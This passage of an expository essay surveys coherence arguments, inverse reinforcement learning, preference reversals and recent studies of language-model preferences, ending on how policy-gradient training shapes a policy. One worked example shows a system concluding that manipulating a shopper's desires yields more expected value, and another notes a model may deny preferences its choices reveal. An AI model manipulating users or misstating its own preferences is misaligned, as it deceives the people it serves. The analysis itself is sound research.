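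Several critics of Shah's argument accept its logic. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls the argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, also accepts that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence.

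Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence still pushes agents towards consistently making certain favoured outcomes more likely. The traveller, for example, has a reason to revise one of her three preferences if she cares about money and notices that she is going round in circles. Once she does, she will head for one city and stay there. The twitching robot has no reason to change, because it isn't losing anything it cares about. So the push depends on the agent already caring about some outcomes.

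People usually grade systems by results. If engineers train a program by trial and error and reward it for completed deliveries, the training will tend to weed out driving in circles, even though some utility function over histories scores circling highest. This is a good reason to expect many trained systems to pursue outcomes, but it depends on how engineers grade them, since coherence alone does not restrict an agent's objective to outcomes.

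Yudkowsky's argument is strongest as the conditional claim that if an agent already pursues outcomes, it will pursue them wastefully unless it gives them consistent utilities. The philosopher Elliott Thornley doubts the argument even in this form.

### Thornley's case against coherence theorems

People who make coherence arguments often cite theorems that supposedly prove an agent risks pursuing dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley (2023) examined the usual candidates in *There are no coherence theorems* and found that none proves this. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Jeffrey and Bolker connect axioms with utilities and do not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a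 loss, but this restricts only beliefs, not preferences.

The complete class theorem comes closest. Roughly, it establishes that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some assignment of nonzero probability to every possible circumstance. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

The remaining arguments are money pumps. In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published one for each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so the case for these three axioms depends largely on whether a money pump can establish completeness.

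Thornley argues that someone who always chooses when she has to can still have incomplete preferences, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer either pot as soon as it gains a dollar. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. In that case she has a *preferential gap*, which completeness forbids.

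A money pump for completeness involves an agent who has no preference between an egg and an album, even when a dollar is added to the egg. She starts with the egg and a dollar. Someone offers her the album for both, and she may accept because she doesn't prefer what she has. He then offers her the egg for the album, and she may accept that too. She now has the egg without the dollar, which she considers worse than what she started with.

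But she need not accept both offers. Thornley suggests that she never choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she would refuse the egg alone. This rule protects her from every money pump for completeness. Thornley also shows that it never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she can predict her own later choices. She would go on to a second choice only if it included something no worse than what she was giving up, and she could then take that option.

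One reply is that an agent with gaps can still gain by committing itself in advance. Take the repair firm that has no exchange rate between profit and running machines, and suppose it refuses every deal that it does not positively prefer. Tomorrow it will have an even chance of each of two offers:

| Offer | Profit | Machines running |
|---|---|---|
| First | −£10 | +2 |
| Second | +£20 | −1 |

The firm prefers neither offer to staying as it is, so it would refuse both. If it commits today to accepting whichever offer comes, it can expect to gain £5 and half a machine. In expectation, the commitment leaves it with more money and more machines than refusing would, and makes it act as if a machine were worth something between £5 and £20.

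This gives the firm a good reason to narrow its gaps, but not to close them. It can accept both deals and still have no view on whether to give up £12 for one machine. The loss also came from the firm's refusing every deal it did not prefer, a rule that an agent with gaps need not follow.

An agent that follows Thornley's rule can mislead an observer about its preferences. A woman who has just given up the egg and the dollar refuses to swap the album for the egg, but she might have accepted the same swap if she had never owned the dollar. An analyst who expects complete preferences will either call her inconsistent or count the past as part of the outcome, as with Sen's apples, and fit a utility function that she does not have.

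### Inferring a reward from a policy

Similar problems arise in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where researchers try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell observed in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere fits anything an agent does, because every policy is then optimal. One early solution was to look for the reward under which the observed policy beats the others by the widest margin. That rules out zero, but the researcher has to add the preference for a wide margin because the data don't supply it.

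Other rewards fit equally well without being empty. One can rescale them all, or add a constant if the agent can't affect how long the task lasts. A less obvious change is *reward shaping*, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount applied at each step. In the discounted total, the Φ(s′) added at one step cancels the Φ(s) subtracted at the next. Over an endless task with bounded Φ, only −Φ(starting state) remains. That is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. If the task ends, Φ must be zero in the final state.

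Suppose a driver goes from the depot to a halfway café and then to a farm, where the task ends. She gets a reward of 10 for reaching the farm and nothing for reaching the café. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 at the café and zero elsewhere:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to café | 0 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| Café to farm | 10 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Discounted total | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |

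If she stops at the café forever, she gets nothing under the original reward. Under the shaped reward, she gets 4.5 on arrival and then loses 0.5 at every step, which also totals zero after discounting. An analyst who recovers the shaped reward might conclude that she enjoys cafés, but the best driving under that reward is exactly the same as under one that counts only the farm.

### What different data can determine

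An agent's mistakes can show how much more it values one option than another, whereas an agent that never made mistakes would show only which option it valued more. Many researchers model people's choices as inverse reward design does, with the probability of each option proportional to exp(β × its value). Under this model, if someone chooses coffee nine times out of ten and tea once, coffee is worth (ln 9)/β, or about 2.2/β, more to her than tea.

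In a 2023 paper, Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out which features of a reward can be determined from different kinds of data. If β is known, an agent's noisy choices determine how much better one action is than another in the same situation. They don't reveal shaping, because it subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s. They also don't reveal how a reward is spread over an action's possible results. For example, getting 10 points for either result of a fair coin toss has the same average as getting 20 for heads and none for tails.

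Comparing short stretches of behaviour can reveal some differences between rewards that choices can't. Someone who judges the drive from the depot to the café by the reward collected on the way would score it 0 under the original reward and 4.5 under the shaped one. This works only if she ignores where the drive ends. If she wants only to reach the farm, she might still rate the drive highly because the farm is the next stop.

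How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. Shaping is harmless to somebody who only wants a good policy, even if the roads change, as long as the reward still depends on where each step leads. But the two rewards for the coin toss stop being equivalent if somebody bends the coin. If heads then has a one in ten chance, a toss is worth 10 points under the first reward and only 2 under the second.

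### Coffee, tea and the missing planner

So far the analyst has known how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an analyst who doesn't. They define a *planner* as a function that takes a reward and produces a policy, so it includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An explanation of behaviour is then a planner and a reward that together produce the observed policy.

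Take an agent that always chooses coffee over tea. At least three pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | −1 |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 1 |
| Always picks coffee, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |

Three agents can all choose coffee every time for different reasons. The first likes coffee, the second hates it but reliably does the opposite of what it wants, and the third has a habit and no preference. Watching them for longer doesn't tell them apart, because all three will keep choosing coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits any policy, given a suitable planner, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the policy.

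The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Suppose a friend has to order for this agent and considers every reward between −1 and 1 possible. If he orders coffee and the agent hates it, the regret is 2, the worst possible. If he tosses a coin to decide, the expected regret is at most 1 whatever the agent likes, and no other method guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to conclude that, in general, no policy can guarantee a regret of less than half the worst case.

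### Why simplicity does not help

The second explanation seems absurd, and the natural response is to choose the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra instruction. So the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest pair.
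2. Anyone who has the policy can build a degenerate pair with another short instruction. One such pair is a planner that follows the policy regardless, with a reward of zero. Another is a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little length. So simplicity can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

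The reward in the second of these degenerate pairs is the one that makes the twitching robot a maximiser.

They also argue that the explanation people would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to record how far each bias distorts each choice. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked about Allais's lotteries, respondents gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Explaining a person's behaviour therefore requires answers to questions that the behaviour doesn't settle.

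Armstrong and Mindermann present this last part as a conjecture. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, because somebody could design one in which the true explanation is a single character. Explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, as is usual when converting simplicity into odds, a ten-bit difference makes one explanation about a thousand times more probable than another. But which explanation is shorter may depend on the language. A built-in command for finding the highest number shortens the coffee-lover explanation, while one for finding the lowest shortens the coffee-hater explanation.

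### More environments

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proposed in 2016 that the observer should see the agent in many environments. In their setting, the reward depends on the state or action, not on where the action leads. Suppose the analyst concludes that leaving the depot is worth 4.5 to the driver. If a landslide closes the road to the café and leaving now takes her to a dead end, she would still leave under that reward but not under a reward for reaching the farm, so her next move distinguishes the two. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's summary of the result, optimal policies in environments with every possible set of dynamics determine the reward except for its scale and an added constant.

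The result holds only if the agent always does what is best for it. Without that assumption, no test can distinguish the coffee hater from the coffee lover. If the hater's ranking of all drinks is the reverse of the lover's, and he always picks the drink he ranks lowest, he will make the same choices as the lover at any price and on any menu. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

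Observing an agent in varied environments can provide evidence against simple habits. An agent that switches to tea when coffee costs £5 isn't following the rule "always take coffee". It could still be following a longer rule that mentions the price, and a rule with enough conditions can fit any behaviour. An ordinary observer would stop believing in the habit at some point, but the observations alone don't rule it out.

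### Assumptions about mistakes

Ruling out the coffee hater requires an assumption about how people make mistakes. The usual model, with a positive β, assumes that people are more likely to choose better options. But it also treats mistakes as independent, and people often repeat the same one. Suppose the dispatcher forgets every Monday that a bridge is closed and sends the truck on a long detour. If the model gives her a one-in-ten chance of choosing the worse route on any one day, then 20 such Mondays in a row have a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Someone using the model will conclude that she likes the detour.

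Owain Evans and colleagues addressed this by building particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, into the model and inferring them together with the agent's preferences. The method works only for biases that somebody has thought of.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, makes the assumption explicit. He imagines that somebody chose a physical structure in order to maximise a utility function u, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which u it was:

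P(u | structure) ∝ P(structure | u) × P(u).

P(u) is higher for simpler functions, and P(structure | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted u would pick this structure. If most structures would serve u equally well, observing this structure is little evidence for u. For example, entropy increases almost everywhere, so the fact that an organism increases entropy does not show that it wants to.

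Simplicity is more useful for identifying the objective here than in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, because assuming that the agent chooses approximately rationally already rules out an agent that minimises its own reward. But this assumption also means that a systematic mistake will tend to look like a desire. Oesterheld writes that in a purely physical world there is nothing but the structure, and the "true intentions" do not really exist, so he doesn't claim to find a hidden fact about what the agent wants.

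Observation can't supply assumptions about what counts as approximately rational or which rewards are likely, so Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions *normative*. They compare the problem to David Hume's claim that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is". People still judge what others want all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. That agreement makes the assumptions usable but doesn't show that they are correct.

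The choice of assumptions also affects what counts as helping. Suppose a shopper buys a product after seeing an advertisement. She may have stayed rational and acquired a new desire, or the advertisement may have overridden desires that have not changed. Her behaviour before and after fits both explanations. Now suppose a system can either serve her original desires, which has a value of 10, or manipulate her into wanting something very easy to provide. Manipulation has a value of 200 if the new desire is genuinely hers, but only 9 if her original desires still count. Even if the system gives the new desire only a 1 per cent probability of being genuine, it expects a value of 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91 from manipulation, which is more than 10, so it manipulates her.

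### Evidence other than choices

An agent's choices can fit more than one objective, and looking inside the agent can sometimes show which one it has. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice matches his bet instead of folding, which is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. She may want to win money and be judging by the cards, which favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging by his confidence.

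If Alice were a program, we could read her code to learn her objective. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if the chance is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and matches the bet if the chance is *below* a half. The first is evidently after money and the second is after Bob. This inference assumes that a variable labelled "chance of winning" actually represents her chance of winning. A brain has no labels, so somebody has to work out which activity represents what.

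To find out what a human Alice wants, one could watch how she plays when she knows Bob's hand, or ask her. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but only because observers already assume so much about people. Her answer is also behaviour, and it is as consistent with a planner that always lies as with one that tells the truth. To treat it as evidence, one has to assume that people usually know what they want and usually say so, which is reasonable for a friend but not for a poker player in the middle of a hand.

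### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers ask whether it is useful to describe a system by an objective at all, rather than which objective it has. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and colleagues compared two ways of describing a system. A *device* description specifies how the system responds to each input, while an *agent* description specifies a function that the system optimises. They used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone.

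Suppose something moves around a grid of 64 squares and reaches the same corner from ten different starting points, each time taking eight steps round a wall. Describing it as a device, by listing its routes, takes 160 bits, at two bits for each of 80 steps. Describing it as an agent takes six bits to name the corner as its goal, plus the bits needed to describe, once, how to find a shortest path. With enough starting points, the agent description becomes shorter. A stone that always falls straight down is easier to describe as a device.

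In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed measuring how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. In a simple version, an agent chooses between coffee and tea 20 times, and random guessing gives each option a probability of a half. If the agent always takes coffee, a utility function that favours coffee predicts every choice with near certainty and improves on guessing by one bit per choice, or 20 bits in total. If the agent takes coffee 15 times, the best prediction gives coffee a probability of three quarters and improves on guessing by only about 3.8 bits in total. An agent that takes each drink ten times scores zero.

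This measure answers the triviality argument only if someone limits the candidate objectives. If the candidates include a function that awards a point for doing whatever the agent does, any fixed policy gets the highest score, and so does the twitching robot. With a narrower list, a low score may mean only that the list left out the agent's goal.

A high score doesn't single out one objective among the candidates. If coffee is the only drink with caffeine, a liking for coffee and a liking for caffeine score the same until someone offers decaffeinated coffee. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) notes that a high score shows only that behaviour comes close to maximising some function, not that a particular function is the agent's own.

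An objective that fits an agent's behaviour may belong to someone else. A thermostat's behaviour fits the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, but that goal is the householder's. The plans of the mechanic whose firm told him to maximise 3x + 2y would fit that function perfectly, though he may care nothing about the firm's profit and follow the formula only because he is paid to. His plans from a week when he knew that his pay was safe and that nobody would check his work would be better evidence of what he values than another year of perfect plans under the usual conditions. If he still followed the formula that week, he might care about profit, or he might be following it out of habit.

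## Whether agents have settled preferences to write down

Anyone who infers an objective from an agent's behaviour assumes that the agent has a ranking to find. An employer makes the same assumption if he asks the dispatcher how much delay she would accept to save £50 and expects her to report an answer she already has rather than make one up. Experiments on gambling gave psychologists and economists a strong reason to doubt this assumption.

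### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like this one:

| | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

In their first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each. If both answers came from a single ranking, the bet a student chose would also get the higher price.

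The students chose the safer bet about half the time, and in 83 per cent of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. For 127 students, this happened every time they chose the safer bet. When students chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safer bet only 6 per cent of the time.

That money was imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another experiment in which 14 students played for real winnings. After a student named a price, a roulette wheel produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the experimenter bought the bet for the amount of the offer. Otherwise, the student played it. Under this rule, students did best by naming exactly what the bet was worth to them. They still reversed in 56 per cent of the cases where they had chosen the safer bet. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the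 same pattern among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the effect away in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They listed possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion and students' suspicion of psychologists, and designed experiments to test them. The reversals persisted in these experiments. Among students on a flat fee, 56 per cent of choices of the safer bet ended in a reversal, compared with 70 per cent among students whose winnings depended on their answers.

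### Were the preferences there before the question?

Perhaps the students had settled preferences and made mistakes in reporting them. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version of this idea. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safer bet, and suppose that students misreport their preference at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The first experiment gave these results:

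| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | a = 8.5% | b = 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | c = 3.1% | d = 45.9% |

If the model is right, then

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c).

The right-hand side is about 0.29, but p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so no value of p fits. The closest fit is p = 0.5, which would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, but one was about 14 times as common as the other.

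This test doesn't rule out lopsided errors, such as a general tendency to overprice long shots. Collins and James (2015) explain reversals by random variation in choice and the effect of the response format. But if the format changes the answer, someone has to decide which format measures the preference.

Random slips also don't explain individual students' answers well. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had chosen a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 all three times, but had priced the first bet at 400 points each time and the second at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied with all these answers. At his final prices, the experimenter could sell him the second bet for 550 points, swap it for the first, which he preferred, and buy that back for 400, so he would lose 150 points each round. Of the 11 students they interviewed, six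 changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about this kind of cycle, known as a money pump, and two refused to change anything.

Many psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, and that how they construct it depends on the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who price an attractive bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, but not far enough for a long shot. Choosing between two bets has no such starting point. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this. The more the long shot could lose compared with the safer bet, the more people chose the safer bet (a correlation of 0.82), but this made no difference to the prices. The ratio of the two possible wins was correlated with which bet people priced higher (0.55) but not with which they chose (−0.03).

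This is good evidence that the students constructed these preferences. It is weaker evidence about preferences in general, because few people have a long-standing opinion about an 11/36 chance of 1,600 points, while someone who has drunk coffee every morning for 30 years has less need to construct a preference about coffee. Practice also matters. James Cox and Grether reduced the number of reversals in 1996 by having people trade repeatedly in a market. The traders may have discovered what they already wanted, or they may have learned from the market which prices to name.

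Some economists accept that people's choices depend on how the options are presented, but hold that each person has consistent true preferences beneath the errors. On this view, a government could work out what people would choose without the errors and help them get it. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that this view treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that no psychological theory explains how the inner agent would arrive at its preferences. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, she might find cake more tempting in one display than in the other, and no rule of reasoning forbids that. So removing her errors may not leave a single ranking of cake and fruit.

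Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct particular mistakes without supposing anyone has such an inner agent. The interviews with the gamblers suggest that he is right about some cases. One student defended his price for a bet by saying it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was much less than a half, he admitted he hadn't been thinking about the odds. He had made a mistake by his own standards, and correcting it doesn't require a theory of his true self. But another student said a bet seemed worth a different amount when he saw it alone, because he wasn't comparing it with anything, and it is hard to say which of his two answers was the error.

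### Options that are neither better nor equal

Someone who gives the same answers however we ask may still lack a complete ranking of her options. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of a person who can stay in a democratic country, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think hard about the choice and judge neither option better.

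The *small-improvement argument* tests whether she is indifferent, as adding a dollar did with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year in salary would make her prefer the job abroad. It doesn't, so her ranking has a gap.

One might object that she has a ranking but doesn't know what it is. If we can't tell which of two sealed envelopes holds more money, adding a pound to one won't help us decide, even though one may well hold more. But opening the envelopes would settle the question. If she knew everything about both lives and still judged neither better, there would be little reason to think she had a hidden ranking.

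A utility function can't leave the gap open. Suppose she rates each option for freedom and security out of ten, and an analyst adds the ratings together with a weight of w on freedom and 1 − w on security:

| | Freedom | Security | Total if w = 0.3 | Total if w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 8 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Move | 2 | 7 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Move with better pay | 2 | 7.5 | 5.85 | 3.65 |

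The function ranks moving above staying if w is below 5/11, and the reverse if w is above 5/11. At exactly 5/11 the two tie, but better pay would then make moving the better option. She has made none of these judgements, so whichever weight the analyst picks, he adds information that she didn't supply.

The analyst could instead keep every weight she considers reasonable, say from 0.3 to 0.7, and count her as preferring an option only if all of those weights favour it. She then prefers moving with better pay to moving without it, but has no preference between either move and staying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations like this, which keep several values separate or replace a single utility with a range. She still has to live somewhere, but if the analyst inferred a weight from the country she ends up in, he would be treating a decision she made without a ranking as evidence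 that she had one.

### Preferences without reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object more broadly that preferences are the wrong place to start an account of what people value. Like Thoma, they complain that a bare preference explains very little. To predict how someone will rank unfamiliar options in ways she would endorse, a modeller needs to know her reasons. The dispatcher's reason is that she doesn't want to let customers down, and "letting someone down" both describes what happens and criticises it. Philosophers call concepts that both describe and evaluate *thick*, and other examples are honesty, health and beauty.

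Applying a thick concept can take much thought. To judge whether an action was helpful, for instance, we have to estimate what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest modelling a decision in three stages. People evaluate the options by several such concepts, combine the evaluations where they can, and act on a ranking that may still have gaps. How they combine the evaluations can depend on the situation. A utility function records at most the result, not the reasons for any trade-off.

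"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" concludes that designers should build each AI system to follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on, rather than to maximise the satisfaction of anyone's preferences. People disagree about standards too, so much of the difficulty then lies in settling those, but an agreement about what an assistant may do needn't include a complete ranking of everything its users care about.

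The main defence of utility functions is that they are useful approximations, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of it. A complete list of someone's comparisons between 500 outcomes would cover 124,750 pairs and give little guidance about outcome 501. A utility function needs only 500 numbers, or far fewer if a formula generates them. The approximation is good where people already trade one thing for another, as the dispatcher does with pounds and hours, but poor for a choice like emigration, even though the numbers look equally precise in both cases.

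### Asking language models to choose

Language models are programs that learn to predict text, and companies usually train them further to answer requests. Researchers have recently tried to find out whether these models have settled preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and versions of Llama and Qwen.

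They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually put each question ten times, and they used both orders. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the formula

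P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

matched the answers as closely as possible. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if a coin toss decided each pair. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such a preference if asked directly.

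This design can establish that a model's answers to hypothetical questions fit a ranking, but not that the ranking depends on what the outcomes mean. A program that always picked whichever description came first in the alphabet would also have no cycles. To exclude superficial rules of this kind, Mazeika and colleagues reworded the questions, changed the labels and translated everything into six other languages. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes.

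All these variants still had the model pick from a pair. Lichtenstein and Slovic found reversals by changing the kind of answer they asked for, and Mazeika and colleagues came closer to that in one test. They asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum, and checked whether it named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so just over 60 per cent of the time. The two kinds of answer are therefore related, but less closely than they should be if the ranking were settled.

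The order of the options mattered too. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome was labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues average the two orders, count the result as a tie, and interpret it as indifference. Averaging made the fitted utilities better at predicting other answers, but it would also produce a tie if the model had a gap in its preferences, or no preferences at all. One test, based on the small-improvement argument, is to add $10 to one of the outcomes. An indifferent model should then choose that outcome in both orders.

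### What models say and what they choose

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), by Zhuojun Gu, Quan Wang and Shuchu Han, applies this distinction to language models. It counts the principles a model endorses in the abstract as its stated preferences, and its decisions in detailed scenarios as its revealed preferences. For example, the researchers asked the model whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and separately told it that it controlled a trolley heading for five people.

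*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, reports a wide gap between the values GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet state and the values their decisions reflect. The researchers ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, once by asking each model to choose between pairs of values and once from its decisions in written dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in their decisions. The rankings from decisions were also more stable across contexts than the direct rankings were across wordings.

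This comparison shows that a model's abstract answers are a poor guide to its answers about particular cases. Because the dilemmas are fictional, it doesn't show what the model would do if its choice had real effects.

The gap also depends on which answers the researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Claude, on the same values and dilemmas. The researchers let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends", and left those answers out of the rankings. When models had this option only for the abstract questions, the two rankings agreed much better. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models also had the option in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because they rarely chose a side. If a model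 declines to choose in 98 per cent of 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 decisions remain for ranking 16 values.

On the abstract questions, the models gave one of the neutral answers at least 48 per cent of the time, and some gave only neutral answers. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that forced choice often hides uncertainty or indifference. This design works well for measuring how much of a ranking comes from the format, but it is less good at showing what a neutral answer means. A model may answer "depends" because it has learned to be careful with moral questions, or because its decision really would depend on details the question left out. Mahajan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Andy Liu and colleagues, in which models shifted from "protective" towards "personal" values once they no longer had to pick one of two answers.

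Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that a model's answer to a hypothetical trolley problem reveals nothing about its preferences, because the model has no reason to think it faces a real choice. In their experiments, published in August 2026, a model had to carry out whichever task it chose. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging in ability from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4.

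In one experiment, each model chose between a task and a version twice as long. For the same amount of output, models tended to choose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. In another, each model chose one question to answer from each of 900 pairs. Nearly all the models chose similar kinds of question. They favoured explaining concepts, avoided ethical judgements, and strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices, as Mazeika and colleagues also found.

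This design can establish that a model is disposed to take on some tasks rather than others, which is all Wang and colleagues claim when they call these dispositions preferences. It doesn't always show what attracts the model. The most popular questions were ones the researchers had worked out backwards from what models wrote when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a taste for leisure. But a language model had composed those questions, while members of the public had written the rest. The same study found that models prefer well-written questions, so the quality of the writing may explain some of the apparent taste for leisure.

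Several of the models also strongly favoured one of the two positions on the screen, a bias that Wang and colleagues removed statistically. A model had to do the task it chose, but it could not turn down both tasks or report no preference. Mahajan and colleagues' results suggest that many models would often report no preference if they could.

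## The objective used in training and the goals of the trained system

Any preferences Wang and colleagues found in language models came from training, which usually includes reinforcement learning. This does not imply that the finished system wants the reward developers used to train it, because that inference ignores what a reward does during training.

### How a score changes a program

The repair firm could train a very simple program to choose between the truck and the van. The program has one adjustable number, θ, which sets the chance of sending the van at

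p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

When θ is 0, the two vehicles are equally likely. Training then repeats three steps. The program picks a vehicle at random, using the chances set by θ. The firm's software scores the result 1 if the part arrives on time and 0 if it is late. Then a learning rule adjusts θ, adding score × (1 − p) after a van and subtracting score × p after a truck.

If the program sends the van on the first morning and the part arrives on time, θ rises to 0.5 and the chance of a van rises to 62 per cent. A second success with the van raises that chance to 71 per cent. A late truck scores 0 and changes nothing. If the program had happened to send the truck first and the part had arrived on time, the chance of a van would have fallen to 38 per cent. The rule makes whatever came before a good score more likely. Methods that work this way are called policy-gradient methods, and they follow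 the same steps in networks with billions of adjustable numbers.

After enough wet mornings, the program nearly always sends the van, and the firm stops training. Only a large value of θ remains from the training. The policy does not contain the score that selected it from many others, so if the firm now starts giving 1 for trucks and 0 for vans, the program will keep sending vans until someone resumes training.

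A planner, by contrast, uses the scoring rule and a model of the roads to predict each vehicle's score every morning, then sends the vehicle with the higher predicted score. If the firm rewrites the scoring rule, the planner changes its choice that same morning.

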